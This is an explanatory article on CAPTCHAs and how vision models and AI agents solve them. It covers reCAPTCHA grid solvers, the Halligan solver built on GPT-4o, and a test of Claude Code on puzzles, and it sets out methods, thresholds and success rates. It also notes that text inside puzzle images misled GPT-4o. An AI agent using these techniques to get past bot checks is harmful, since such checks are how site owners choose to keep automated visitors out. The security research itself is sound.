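# AI models that solve CAPTCHAs, and what makes an AI agent stop at a bot check

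## What is a CAPTCHA, and why was it expected to stop machines?

A CAPTCHA is an automated test that a website uses to tell human visitors from programs. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart", and most people know it as a small box with the words "I'm not a robot". For example, a visitor opening an email account fills in a name and a password and clicks the box. Either a tick appears at once, or the website shows a grid of photographs and asks the visitor to pick out every one that shows a bus. If the grid appears, the form goes through only after an acceptable answer.

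Automated sign-ups harm an email provider when there are many of them. Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, the computer scientists who coined the term CAPTCHA, gave examples of automated abuse in *CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security* (2003). Some programs signed up for thousands of free accounts every minute, and others ran through a dictionary of likely passwords until one worked. The paper also describes an online poll from November 1999, in which the news site Slashdot asked for the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program to vote for their own department, and students at MIT responded with another. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000.

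The list has since grown to include scraping (copying a site's content in bulk) and credential stuffing (using a program to try stolen passwords on site after site), according to *Robot Visions* (Sivakorn and Gottlieb, 2026). Ticket sellers also face programs that buy up seats, and Ticketmaster won a default judgment against a company that sold software to bypass its CAPTCHA.

Web crawlers, the programs search engines use to index pages, were a milder case on the 2003 list. A site owner who did not want them could already add a tag to the page, which von Ahn and colleagues paraphrased as "no bots, please". Crawlers from large companies respected the tag, but it was only a request. An owner who wanted a guarantee needed a test that the crawler would fail.

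### The argument from hard problems

Von Ahn and colleagues took their reasoning from cryptography. Cryptographers cannot prove that nobody will ever factor a 1,024-bit number in reasonable time, so they usually state this openly as an assumption, then show that anyone who breaks the cipher must have found a way to factor such numbers. A CAPTCHA replaces factoring with an unsolved problem in artificial intelligence.

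The formal definition of a CAPTCHA uses three numbers, α, β and η. At least a fraction α of people must pass the test with a probability greater than β, which only a trial on real people can establish. If any program passes with a probability greater than η, it must be possible to build a solution to a stated hard AI problem around that program. For the distorted words that Yahoo then showed at sign-up, the problem is to identify the word in a randomly distorted image.

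The idea was attractive because it promised a benefit whether or not a program could pass the test. If no program passes, the website can tell people from computers, and if one does, its author has solved a useful problem in machine vision. Von Ahn and colleagues called this a win-win situation and hoped it would draw security researchers, and even spammers, into advancing AI.

In the paper, a problem is "hard" if no current program solves it and AI researchers agree that a solution is difficult to find. Von Ahn and colleagues explained that this consensus could not be replaced by a proof, because the human brain passes the test and they counted the brain as a program. They also granted that many AI researchers expected every such problem to be solved eventually. This worried them less because a CAPTCHA needs to hold only for a minute or so, while an encrypted letter may have to stay secret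 for decades. A solver invented next year can't be used to open accounts this year, and by then the website could have switched to another puzzle.

They also proposed setting more puzzles to stop programs that pass some of the time. If the best program passes one in ten, asking for two in a row cuts its chances to one in a hundred. People also make mistakes, so more generally the tester sets m puzzles and accepts anyone who gets more than k right. The number of puzzles needed grows roughly with 1/(β − η)², where β is people's success rate and η is the best program's. If the gap between them shrinks from 80 percentage points to 10, a visitor faces about 64 times as many puzzles, and if there is no gap, adding puzzles doesn't help.

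The code of a CAPTCHA also had to be public, so that the only secret was the random choice of puzzle. Otherwise an attacker who obtained a hidden list of answers could pass without advancing AI at all. Several systems now called CAPTCHAs do not meet this condition, because they depend on scoring rules that their makers keep secret.

### From distorted words to picture grids

The early CAPTCHAs showed distorted text, and programs began to read it almost immediately. The 2003 paper reports that a program by Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik passed Yahoo's test about 80% of the time. *How to Break CaptchaStar*, a later paper on a different puzzle, reports that Mori and Malik's published attack reached 92% on images with a single word and 33% on a harder version with three words. A year later, Chellapilla and Simard broke six more designs, including Google's and Ticketmaster's.

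Website owners responded by changing the distortions, and for some years that was enough. The most widely used service was reCAPTCHA, which started in 2007 and was bought by Google in 2009. It showed two words, one with a known answer and one from a scanned book that text-recognition software had failed to read, so visitors helped digitise the book while proving they were human. In *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues tested a program written specifically to solve reCAPTCHA. It solved 30% of the images from early 2008 and 18% of those from late 2009, while people solved 75–90%. By the end of January 2010, reCAPTCHA had changed its images again, and the program was out of date.

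*Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues, 2013) describes a neural network that Google built to read house numbers in street photographs, and which also made distorted text ineffective as a CAPTCHA. Older programs located the characters, separated them and then identified them one by one, so much of the distortion was designed to make them hard to separate. The new network read the whole sequence directly from the image. It was right 99.8% of the time on the hardest category of reCAPTCHA text.

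Vinay Shet, who co-wrote it, was also the product manager who announced the replacement a year later. In *Are you a robot?*, Shet (2014) introduced the checkbox now known as reCAPTCHA v2 and remarked that it would be easier to just ask visitors whether they were robots. When a visitor clicks the box, Google's software calculates a reputation score. This score estimates how likely the visitor is to be human, based on cookies, browsing history and browser data. Visitors with a good score get the tick, and doubtful ones get a picture test. The later v3 has no checkbox and gives the site owner a score between 0.0 and 1.0.

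Among Google's competitors, Intuition Machines makes hCaptcha, which uses picture puzzles much like Google's. The Chinese firm GeeTest became known for a slider that the visitor drags until a puzzle piece fits its gap. The web-security company Cloudflare makes Turnstile, which usually shows no puzzle. "Bot check" is the broader term for any test for automation on a website, whether or not the visitor sees a puzzle.

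The first picture puzzles did not last long either. A visitor saw a sample image, usually with a hint such as "wine", and had to choose the matching images from nine candidates. In *I Am Robot* (2016), Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis sent the pictures to image-labelling services and compared the returned labels with the hint. Their system passed 70.78% of 2,235 live puzzles, taking about 19 seconds on each.

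The 70.78% was measured while Google was marking leniently and would pass an answer with one wrong picture. In a simulation on 700 saved puzzles, the best labelling service chose exactly the right pictures in 40.2% of cases, and passed about 60% once the researchers allowed for the leniency. So the 70.78% is neither a challenge accuracy (the share of single puzzles answered exactly right) nor a session success rate (the share of visits in which the site finally lets the visitor through, after one or more puzzles). Google was also reusing its pictures, and the system could match them against a file of 3,000 labelled ones. Some of the success therefore came from weaknesses in Google's implementation rather than from solving a hard AI problem, which is the outcome the win-win argument had tried to rule out by definition. Google tightened both the pictures and the risk scoring after the researchers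 reported their findings. Even so, one of the three, Polakis, said in a 2018 conference talk, *In Deep Trouble*, that it was unrealistic to keep separating people from bots by straightforward tasks.

Today's reCAPTCHA has two kinds of grid. One consists of nine separate pictures, three by three, with an instruction such as "select all images with a fire hydrant". The visitor judges each picture separately. In some versions, a new picture replaces each one correctly selected, and the visitor continues until no hydrants remain. The other grid is one photograph cut into sixteen squares, four by four, and the visitor has to select every square that contains part of an object, such as a motorcycle. The visitor has to recognise the motorcycle and see where it begins and ends, because a square may show only a mirror against the road. Of 1,000 puzzles that Sivakorn and Gottlieb collected from live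 websites, 662 were of the nine-picture kind and 338 of the sixteen-square kind. Solvers published in 2024 and 2026 pass more than 90% of sessions with these grids.

### Solving for hire

The two-sided argument considered only programs, but a spammer can also pay people to solve CAPTCHAs, and by the late 2000s there was an industry for it. Motoyama and colleagues studied the trade both as customers and as hired workers. In one of their examples, a program for creating Gmail accounts in bulk fills in the form until it reaches the CAPTCHA, then sends the image to a solving service. The service passes it to a worker, who types the answer, and the program enters it and completes the registration. The customer pays $2 per thousand solutions, of which the worker receives $1.

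Solving CAPTCHAs takes no training and can be done over the internet, so the work moved to where labour was cheapest. Advertised pay fell from as much as $10 per thousand CAPTCHAs in 2007 to $1.50 by mid-2008 and commonly 75 cents by 2010, as recruiters moved from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. Over about five months, the researchers sent CAPTCHAs from popular websites to eight services. Despite the low pay, seven of the eight returned correct answers 86–89% of the time, with a median response time of 14 seconds.

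Software could hardly compete with such prices. Motoyama and colleagues supposed that a program to solve one new type of CAPTCHA would cost $10,000 to write and be right 30% of the time. If human labour cost 50 cents per thousand CAPTCHAs, the program would have to be used about 65 million times to pay for itself, and the website would probably have changed its puzzle long before then. The owner of one solving service told the researchers that he had dabbled in automated solving and found it "a big waste of time".

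They concluded that a CAPTCHA is better understood as a cost than as a technical obstacle. It protects an account as long as the account is worth less to an attacker than the price of a solution. The 2003 paper defines a CAPTCHA as a cryptographic protocol, but the economic view is now so common that *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes the original premise as economic "rather than cryptographic". Krebs on Security (2012) went further and called CAPTCHAs ineffective against automated sign-ups and comment spam as long as people would solve them for pennies a day. This seems too strong. A tenth of a cent per account matters little to somebody who sells the accounts, but it would deter many schemes that are only worthwhile when accounts are free, probably including ballot-stuffing for one's own university.

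By 2016 software could solve picture CAPTCHAs about as well as hired workers. Sivakorn and colleagues gave 700 saved puzzles to a professional solving service, whose workers passed 321 (45.9%) and took 22.5 seconds on average. A version of the researchers' own system, running on ordinary hardware without paid services, passed 41.57% in 20.9 seconds.

### Models that see and agents that browse

Until then, every solver had been built specifically to solve CAPTCHAs. A vision-language model is a general tool that takes images and text together and responds with text or actions. CLIP, a forerunner of current models, learned from 400 million pictures with accompanying text to score how well a picture fits a phrase. Given a photograph and the words "fire hydrant", it returns a score, even though nobody has trained it on CAPTCHAs. Doing a task without training on examples of it is called zero-shot.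 This ability weakens the calculation by Motoyama and colleagues, in which $10,000 bought a solver for one type of puzzle and a change of puzzle wiped out the investment. A general model costs vastly more to build, but its developer has already paid for it for other reasons, and the next type of puzzle may need no new solver. General models can still fail, however. As recently as September 2026, Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, relayed an account of a powerful Claude model that hesitated over an odd-shape-out puzzle until it timed out.

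A browser agent uses such a model to operate websites. The user states a task in ordinary language, such as renewing a parking permit. The agent reads the page from a screenshot or the underlying text, clicks or types, checks the result, and repeats this until the task is done or it gets stuck. Eventually it reaches an "I'm not a robot" box. Unlike the programs on the 2003 list, which mostly worked in bulk and against the site's interests, a browser agent may be doing a single task for someone entitled to the permit, but the site's owner cannot easily tell the two apart. The agent can try the puzzle, or it can pause and ask its user to complete that step, which is known as a hand-off.

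A CAPTCHA that an agent cannot pass is a capability barrier, and it works whatever the agent's instructions are. If the agent can pass, the outcome depends on its disposition and on developer policy. Disposition is what the agent tends to do when it has a choice. Developer policy is the developer's rules on bot checks, set through training, instructions, product design or terms of use. Two rates separate capability from disposition and policy. The attempt rate is the share of bot checks that an agent tries to pass, and the solve rate is the share of those attempts that succeed. The share of checks it passes is the product of the two, so a pass rate of 50% could reflect failed attempts or checks the agent never attempted. In 2003, the big companies' crawlers had an attempt rate near zero at pages with the "no bots" tag, although they could have read all of them.

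## How do vision models solve reCAPTCHA's image grids?

A solver has to turn each reCAPTCHA grid into a list of squares to click. In the nine-picture grid, it decides whether each picture shows the requested object. In the sixteen-square grid, it has to find the object and work out which squares contain part of it. Researchers have done both with models trained on the objects that appear in reCAPTCHA, and more recently with general models not trained for this task.

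### Models trained for the grids

Image-labelling services that had worked well in 2016 did poorly once Google moved from pictures of wine and sushi to street scenes. *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2* (Hossen, Tu and colleagues, 2021) tested four such services on 100 live puzzles each, and they solved between 19% and 47%. A square with a crosswalk often also contained a car and a traffic light, and the service might label everything except the crosswalk. A bus could also span several squares, some showing only a small part of it.

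The researchers switched to object detection, in which a model draws a box around each object in the whole picture and names it. They chose a detector from the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family, which is fast enough for a timed test because it processes an image in a single pass. Their system passed 656 of 788 live tests (83.25%), in about 20 seconds each. A test could contain more than one puzzle, but most of the tests it passed needed only one.

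Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, used two versions of YOLOv8, a later member of the family. For the nine-picture grid, they took a classifier already trained to recognise objects in general and fine-tuned it, meaning they continued its training on pictures from reCAPTCHA. They started with 11,774 labelled pictures from a public collection and added more that their program had gathered. A model proposed labels for the new pictures, and the researchers corrected them by hand. The resulting set had about 14,000 pictures in 13 classes, such as bicycles, bridges and hydrants.

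For each picture in a grid, the classifier divides a probability of 1 among the 13 classes. The solver clicks the picture if the class named in the instruction gets more than 0.2, so that class doesn't have to be the model's first choice. If the model gives a picture 0.6 for "car" and 0.3 for "bus", the solver clicks it in puzzles about either one. This is sensible because a street photograph may well contain both. In the version where new pictures replace the ones clicked, the solver repeats the procedure on each new picture.

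The classifier's first choice was correct for 82.4% of test pictures, and the correct class was among its first five choices for 99.5%. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) reports 75.69% for the same classifier when every class is given equal weight, however common it is. Many of the classifier's mistakes do no harm in a grid puzzle. If the puzzle asks for hydrants, the model only has to separate hydrants from everything else, so mistaking a bridge for a bus doesn't matter. Its chance of getting all nine pictures right should therefore be higher than the roughly 17% found by raising 0.824 to the ninth power.

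For the sixteen-square grid, Plesner's team used a YOLOv8 segmentation model, which marks the pixels that belong to an object. The solver clicked every square that contained any of those pixels. The team had no large set of labelled puzzles for this task, so they used the model as published. It covered only 9 of the 13 classes, and the solver skipped puzzles that asked for one of the other four.

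In a 2024 paper, Plesner and colleagues report that their system solved 100% of the CAPTCHAs, compared with 68–71% for earlier systems. The 100% is the share of runs, in sets of 50 to 100, that ended with Google letting the program through, however many puzzles that took. Skipped puzzles did not count as failures. The 70.78% from 2016 is the share of individual puzzles solved, and a system with that rate may also get through nearly every time if it can keep trying. The 68–71% range also omits the 83.25% that Hossen and colleagues had achieved, although the 2024 paper cites their work. Plesner and colleagues' system did not reach 100% in every set-up they tried. In one early series, the program passed about twenty times in a row, and then Google kept sending puzzles until the researchers gave up after nearly 200.

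The researchers also compared the program with a person. The final version of the program needed an average of 2.71 puzzles to pass and the person needed 3.50, though the median was two for both. The p-value was 0.11, which means that a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about one time in nine if there were no real difference. This is weak evidence that the two are equally good at the puzzles, because only one person took part, and Google gave that person mostly click-and-replace puzzles while the program received mostly the other two kinds. The number of puzzles also depends on how much Google trusts the visitor, and both used a browser with a real user's cookies and history, which sharply reduced the program's count. The comparison does show that the number of puzzles alone could not reliably distinguish the program from the person.

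### Scoring a picture by its similarity to a phrase

The classifier that Plesner's team published has only 13 classes, so it can't solve puzzles about other objects. Salman and Bicakci later encountered puzzles about boats, taxis and tractors, none of which are among its classes. Sivakorn and Gottlieb avoided this problem by using CLIP, which scores how well any picture matches any phrase.

CLIP converts the picture and the phrase into two long lists of numbers, each defining a direction in a space with many dimensions. The fit between them is measured by the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. During training, CLIP learned to place pictures close to their own captions and away from other captions, so a photograph of a hydrant ends up near the words "fire hydrant" even though nobody defined hydrants as a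 class.

For each of the nine pictures, Sivakorn and Gottlieb calculate two similarities and subtract one from the other:

score = similarity to "a photo of {keyword}" − similarity to "a photo of something else"

The solver clicks a picture if its score reaches a threshold, which is 0.02 in the paper's example for the keyword "cars". A picture of a car on a road has a similarity of 0.32 to the first phrase and 0.28 to the second, so it scores +0.04 and the solver clicks it. A picture of a building has similarities of 0.27 and 0.29, so it scores −0.02 and the solver skips it. An empty road scores slightly above zero, presumably because roads and cars often appear together, but the solver skips it too because its score is below the threshold.

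The first similarity isn't enough by itself. In the example, a building with no car has a similarity of 0.27, only 0.05 below the picture with a car. Subtracting the second similarity removes some of the similarity that any photograph has to the words "a photo of". The resulting scores usually lie between −0.10 and +0.10, so moving the threshold by as little as 0.01 can change the answer.

The researchers chose the threshold using the same 1,000 hand-labelled puzzles on which they measured accuracy, so the solver's measured accuracy may be slightly too high. The effect is probably small, because they adjusted only one number and had 662 nine-picture puzzles to adjust it on. "Zero-shot" is still a fair description of CLIP, which they did not train any further, though the solver as a whole involved some tuning.

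The largest version of CLIP answered 387 of the 662 challenges exactly right, or 58%. A version with about one-seventh as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) managed 52%. These figures understate how well CLIP recognises objects, because one mistake among nine pictures makes the whole answer wrong. If mistakes on each picture were independent, a solver that was right about 94% of the time on single pictures would solve 57% of the challenges. According to Sivakorn and Gottlieb, many of the remaining errors involve pictures that show only a small part of the object. Google does not publish its standard for how much of the object is enough, and no choice of threshold reproduces it.

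CLIP's ability to accept any keyword has probably not helped very much so far, because Google uses few keywords. Hossen's team found 19 kinds of object in 10,385 puzzles from 2019. Sivakorn and Gottlieb found 13 keywords in 1,000 puzzles, and five of them (bicycles, buses, crosswalks, motorcycles and cars) accounted for 76%. A solver trained on the usual objects can skip the occasional puzzle that asks for something rarer, such as a tractor. CLIP's advantage would be much greater if Google switched to new objects such as mailboxes and umbrellas, because a trained solver would need new labelled pictures, while CLIP would need only the new words.

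The two approaches can also work together. Salman and Bicakci used the classifier from 2024 when it was confident, which took 4 milliseconds per picture, and passed the rest to a freely available vision-language model that took 225 milliseconds. The combination was right 85.4% of the time across 16 classes, better than either model alone. They then used the slower model's answers as labels to retrain the classifier, which usually learned to recognize a new kind of object after one or two puzzles.

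This arrangement also weakens another defence, distorting the pictures. Google was already doing this in 2020, when 52 of the 1,048 images that Hossen's team examined were very noisy. The team's detectors found 114 of the 203 target objects in those 52 images, and 167 after further training on distorted pictures. Salman and Bicakci altered each pixel very slightly, in a pattern calculated to mislead the published classifier, and its accuracy fell from 83% to 0%. The vision-language model was still 75% accurate on the altered pictures, and retraining the classifier on that model's answers brought the classifier's accuracy back up to 65%.

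### From a box to sixteen squares

CLIP classifies an image as a whole and does not locate objects within it. When Sivakorn and Gottlieb applied it to the sixteen-square grid one square at a time, it solved only 12.7% of the puzzles. Part of the drop comes from the larger number of squares. A solver with 94% accuracy per square would complete about 37% of sixteen-square grids if its errors were independent. The rest presumably comes from cutting up the photograph, since half a wheel or a strip of white paint would be hard to identify without the surrounding squares.

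The solver uses OWLv2, a detector that can search a photograph for objects matching any phrase. OWLv2 examines the whole photograph and returns a box around each object it finds, with a confidence between 0 and 1. The solver discards boxes with a confidence below 0.5. It then lays the four-by-four grid over the photograph and clicks each square where a box covers at least 10% of the area.

For example, if the photograph is 400 pixels wide and 400 high, each square in a four-by-four grid measures 100 by 100. The detector draws a box around a motorcycle that runs from 130 to 305 pixels across and from 92 to 290 pixels down, touching nine squares. In the second row, the box covers 70% of the second square, all of the third and 5% of the fourth. In the third row, it covers 63%, 90% and 4.5% of the same squares, and in the top row it covers no more than 8% of any square. The solver clicks the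 four squares in the middle and ignores the other five.

However, a box around a motorcycle always includes some background, because a motorcycle isn't rectangular. In an example from the paper, the detector found the motorcycle with a confidence of 0.71, but the box extended below it and covered 55.4% of a square that contained only road. The solver clicked that square and got the puzzle wrong.

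Accuracy rose by only 1–2% when Sivakorn and Gottlieb added a segmentation model to OWLv2, even though tracing an object's outline, as the segmentation model in the 2024 system does, should avoid this kind of error. The shape of the box therefore can't be the main difficulty. Deciding what counts as a match may be a larger one. It is unclear, for example, whether a motorcycle includes its rider, or whether a second motorcycle far down the street should be selected too. Solvers also have to guess how much of a square an object must fill, because only Google knows the rule. Salman and Bicakci require 1%, Sivakorn and Gottlieb require 10%, and Hossen's team set no minimum.

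OWLv2 solved 147 of 338 sixteen-square puzzles, a challenge accuracy of 43.5%. It did well on compact objects, with 72.7% on buses and 65.3% on traffic lights, but solved only about 35% of the 200 motorcycle and bicycle puzzles. It solved 55% of the other 138. It failed all 24 crosswalk puzzles because it made no confident detections of the flat pattern painted on the road.

Both models are free to download. They ran on an ordinary laptop without a dedicated graphics card and took less than a second per puzzle, so the electricity costs almost nothing.

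### A general assistant on the same puzzles

In a separate test, Sivakorn and Gottlieb gave puzzles to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, running Claude Sonnet 5. They wrote instructions in plain English and supplied no solving program. For the nine-picture grid, they told the assistant to list the objects in each picture before deciding whether the keyword was among them. The assistant opened the saved images and reported which squares it would select.

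It gave exactly the right answer to 191 of 200 nine-picture puzzles (95.5%) and to 101 of 200 sixteen-square puzzles (50.5%). On the nine-picture puzzles it was far ahead of CLIP, and seven of its nine errors involved borderline questions about vehicles, such as whether a box truck is a car. On the sixteen-square puzzles it beat OWLv2 by only seven percentage points, although it is much better at recognising objects. Most of its errors there involved one to three squares at the edge of an object that it had recognised correctly. This fits the results from OWLv2 and suggests that the sixteen-square grid is hard because of the squares at the edges of objects.

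A person labelled the puzzles by hand, and Google's own answers are not public. Challenge accuracy in this study therefore measures agreement with that person, including on squares where reasonable people would disagree. On the sixteen-square grid, Google might have accepted some of the 99 assistant answers that were marked wrong and rejected some that were marked right.

The assistant was also slow and expensive. A nine-picture puzzle took it 38.4 seconds on average and cost $0.15, while a sixteen-square puzzle took 83.7 seconds and cost $0.27. Each puzzle required several steps, and the model had to reprocess the accumulated conversation at each one. Human solving services charge $2 per thousand puzzles, so the assistant was far too expensive to compete with them.

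Its slowness mattered more on live websites, where a reCAPTCHA session expires after about two minutes without an answer. The slowest sixteen-square puzzle took over four and a half minutes. In a small live trial, sessions with one simple puzzle succeeded consistently, but longer ones often ran out of time. The researchers saw no failures caused by choosing the wrong squares. They did not calculate a session success rate because the trial was too small and the result depended heavily on speed.

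### Why sessions succeed more often than single puzzles

The laptop models had no such problem with time. Sivakorn and Gottlieb ran CLIP and OWLv2 together in 500 live sessions, using CLIP for the nine-picture grids and OWLv2 for the sixteen-square ones, and stopped any session that reached 20 puzzles. Although each model had solved fewer than 60% of single puzzles in the earlier test, Google let the solver through in 463 sessions (92.6%). The median successful session took three puzzles and 57 seconds.

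Most of the explanation is that a visitor who fails a puzzle usually gets another one. Let p be the probability of solving one puzzle, so that the probability of failing it is 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that failing one does not change the chances on the next, the probability of failing k puzzles in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, or (1 − p)ᵏ. In all other cases the solver succeeds at least once, and the probability of that is

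1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

OWLv2 solves a puzzle with probability 0.435, so it fails with probability 0.565. The probability of failing five in a row is 0.565⁵, or about 0.058, which leaves a 94.2% chance of at least one success in five attempts. For CLIP, which solves 58% of puzzles, the chance is 98.7%.

The inventors of the CAPTCHA proposed asking for two correct answers in a row, which lowers a solver's chance of passing. A solver with p = 0.435 has a 19% chance of solving both puzzles. But if the website offers five such pairs, the solver's chance of completing at least one rises to 65%. Setting more puzzles protects a website only if it also limits retries.

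The formula underestimates how often long sessions fail. With p = 0.435 and 20 attempts, it predicts about one failure in 90,000 sessions, but the solver failed in 37 out of 500. Successful sessions averaged 4.8 puzzles, compared with the 2.3 expected at p = 0.435 if one correct answer were always enough. The formula requires only one success, but Google sometimes asks for several puzzles even when the answers are right.

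The failed sessions also show that attempts within a session are not always independent. Their median length was 20 puzzles, the limit the researchers had set. All attempts in a session come from the same visitor, so if Google distrusts that visitor, the distrust carries over to the next puzzle. Sivakorn and Gottlieb attribute the failures to this continuing suspicion rather than to wrong answers. Sivakorn and colleagues had already found in 2016 that several wrong answers in a short time brought harder puzzles, which means that p falls as the session goes on.

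In the 2026 paper, Sivakorn and Gottlieb also conclude that the sixteen-square grid is the main cause of failure, which is hard to reconcile with the first explanation. Sessions made up entirely of nine-picture puzzles succeeded 99.5% of the time, while 36 of the 37 failures came from sessions in which at least half the puzzles had sixteen squares. OWLv2 was also less accurate on the sixteen-square grid. Both explanations may be partly right, because Google decides which puzzles a visitor sees. In tests by Hossen and colleagues, a browser that Google treated as suspicious received more click-and-replace puzzles and more noisy images. If Google also gives suspicious visitors more sixteen-square grids, then those grids are partly a sign of distrust. The published totals aren't enough to separate the two causes.

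A smaller test of general models showed the same gap between success on single puzzles and success in whole sessions. In *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*, Roundtable, a company that develops systems for proving that a visitor is human, tested three leading 2025 models on Google's demonstration page. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60% of trials, though it solved only 47.1% of the fixed nine-picture grids, 21.2% of those with replacement pictures and none of the sixteen-square ones. The agents saw about five images per trial, so they could fail several and still pass. GPT-5 passed only 28% of trials, largely because it reasoned for so long that the puzzles timed out.

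Lenient marking may raise session success further, because Google may accept near misses that challenge accuracy counts as wrong. For instance, according to Sivakorn and Gottlieb, it may accept an answer to a motorcycle puzzle that includes the squares with the rider. In 2016, Sivakorn and colleagues found that it also accepted answers with one picture missing if the puzzle had more than two correct pictures, but not answers with both a missing and a wrong picture.

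Google seems to have become stricter after that, at least for some puzzles. Hossen and colleagues deliberately made mistakes on click-and-replace puzzles, trying eight combinations of mistakes 50 times each. Google accepted no answers for five of the combinations and at most 3 out of 50 for each of the others. When a website owner chose the setting "Easiest for user", Google occasionally overlooked one missing or extra square. Leniency therefore depends on the kind of puzzle and the owner's settings, and it has changed over time. Sivakorn and Gottlieb did not measure it separately in 2026, so it is unclear how much of their 92.6% it explains.

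## How do general-purpose systems solve puzzles they were not trained on?

A solver for Google's picture grids cannot solve a puzzle that asks the visitor to rotate a picture. Its classifier has a fixed list of objects, and its program expects nine or sixteen squares and can only click them. Even a much smaller change, such as a request for an object outside that list, may defeat it.

*Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* (2025), by Teoh, Lin and colleagues, points out that a vendor can easily change a puzzle, while an attacker then has to collect new pictures, label them and train again. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of language-model agents in computer security, also describes specialised solvers as ineffective once defenders introduce new variants. Variety could therefore protect websites even if every individual puzzle was breakable. Teoh and colleagues built a solver called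 Halligan to test whether variety still protects websites. It runs on GPT-4o, a general model that OpenAI released in 2024, and needs no training for a new type of puzzle.

### Solving a puzzle by searching

Halligan starts from a picture of the puzzle. GPT-4o describes the regions in the picture, works out which one contains the instruction and which one the visitor has to act on, and states the goal in words. For example, if the visitor has to swap two neighbouring icons in a three-by-three grid to line up three matching ones, the goal is a grid with three matching icons in a line.

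Next, Halligan describes the puzzle in a standard vocabulary. Frames are regions of the picture, such as the grid. Elements are objects inside a frame, such as the icons, and keypoints are single spots that a visitor might click. Halligan also records what the visitor can do with each part, such as click it, drag it or swap it with another. This lets it describe both a slider and a grid of icons as a list of parts and permitted moves.

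This list defines the possible answers. Nine icons in a square have twelve pairs of neighbours, so the example has twelve possible swaps. Halligan tries out moves and has GPT-4o judge which resulting picture comes closest to the goal. The 2026 survey describes the search as hill climbing, in which the solver keeps moving to the best nearby option until no nearby option is better. The result is a short program that carries out the answer on the page.

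GPT-4o only has to compare candidates rather than produce the whole answer at once, which seems to be much easier for it. Fehrensen and Hubler (2026), in *Breaking Darknet CAPTCHAs with general purpose LLM*, tested this difference on ten puzzles in which the visitor rotates the centre of a picture until it fits its surroundings. GPT-4o solved one puzzle when it had to give the angle, and five when it could choose among eight rotated versions. Grok 4.20, with its reasoning mode off, went from one to seven.

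Halligan solved 1,577 (60.7%) of the 2,600 puzzles in a benchmark covering 26 types. PaperTrace's research summary, *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*, reports that Halligan solved at least some puzzles of every type. It averaged 65% on puzzles where the visitor clicks or swaps things and 29% on those where the visitor drags or slides them. Searching twelve possible swaps is easier than searching several hundred slider positions, most of which are nearly right.

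Few of Halligan's failures came from misread instructions. The project page for *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* sorts the 1,023 failures by cause. In 488 of them, GPT-4o picked the wrong candidate. In 280, the answer was nearly right (for example, a slider was a few pixels off), and in 218, an image-recognition tool gave Halligan bad information. The page lists 7 cases of misread instructions but also gives their share as 3.6%, which would be 37 cases. The total also requires 37.

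Salman and Bicakci put Halligan's cost at $2.40 per 100 puzzles and its median time at 21.8 seconds. If that price includes failed attempts, each correct answer costs about 4 cents. Hired workers are still far cheaper. But Motoyama and colleagues allowed $10,000 for a solver that handles one type of puzzle, and Halligan could attempt more than 400,000 puzzles of any type for the same money.

### A month of unfamiliar puzzles

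A benchmark shows only how a solver performs on puzzles its designers had already seen. For a harder test, Teoh and colleagues joined 2Captcha, a service that pays people to solve CAPTCHAs, and used the solver Halligan on the puzzles they received over 30 days. It solved 70.6% of them. According to the project page for *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*, 17 of the 26 puzzle types it encountered were not in the benchmark.

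The paper's abstract says Halligan solved 70.6% of previously unseen puzzles, but that figure seems to cover every puzzle it received, and five of the nine vendors were already in the benchmark. PaperTrace lists results for seven of the vendors, which allows a rough comparison. Halligan solved 1,576 of 1,873 puzzles (84%) from the three vendors that were not in the benchmark, and 498 of 1,039 (48%) from the four that were. Its lowest rates were on GeeTest (25%) and Arkose (33%), both in the benchmark.

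Unfamiliar puzzles were not necessarily difficult for Halligan. The new vendors may have used easier puzzles, and nobody outside OpenAI can rule out that GPT-4o had seen similar ones in training. Even so, the result is a problem for vendors who rely only on a new design, because an attacker would not have needed any labelled examples.

Changes to the puzzle's surroundings had a larger effect. Noise, blur, distracting banners and misleading text in the picture cut Halligan's solve rate by 15.4% to 49.6%. PaperTrace reports that the text was the most effective because GPT-4o followed written instructions unrelated to the puzzle. Filtering the pictures first recovered much of the loss.

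### A solver that learns from its own answers

Halligan has to call GPT-4o for every puzzle, even when it has already processed many of the same type. Salman and Bicakci wanted a solver that becomes faster with practice, so their system trains its fast classifier on the answers of its slower vision-language model, without human labeling. If a puzzle asks for taxis, the slower model picks out the pictures that show one, and those pictures become training examples for the classifier.

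The system's 85.4% accuracy was measured on single stored pictures, with 16 labels to choose from. In 100 live sessions on Google's demonstration page, it solved 181 of 206 puzzles at the first attempt (87.9%) and eventually passed every session. Halligan's comparable figure for reCAPTCHA is 68%.

Salman and Bicakci tested the learning separately, on stored pictures. They estimated that one puzzle supplies three to five pictures of the requested object, so ten pictures are equivalent to about two puzzles. After training on ten pictures of an object, the classifier recognised 96% of the taxis and 84% of the tractors it had not seen. It recognised only 48% of the boats after training on five pictures, and the researchers had only one more boat picture for training. Nearly all the taxis were yellow cars on a street, while the boats included rowing boats, yachts and speedboats. These percentages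 are rough because each trial used only five test pictures, though the researchers averaged the results over ten trials.

Training the classifier on a new object also lowered its accuracy on the old classes, from 83.1% to 76.3% after five pictures of taxis and to 65.9% after five pictures of boats. The drop after boats is large enough that an attacker might do better to use the slower model for boats, since it recognised all of them.

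The researchers' most ambitious experiment extended their test with altered pictures to simulate a year of changing defences. Each "month" was one of twelve rounds of computation on reCAPTCHA pictures, with no website involved. In each round, a simulated vendor altered the pictures to mislead its own copy of the classifier. The solver relabelled the altered pictures and retrained, then the vendor updated its copy and calculated new changes.

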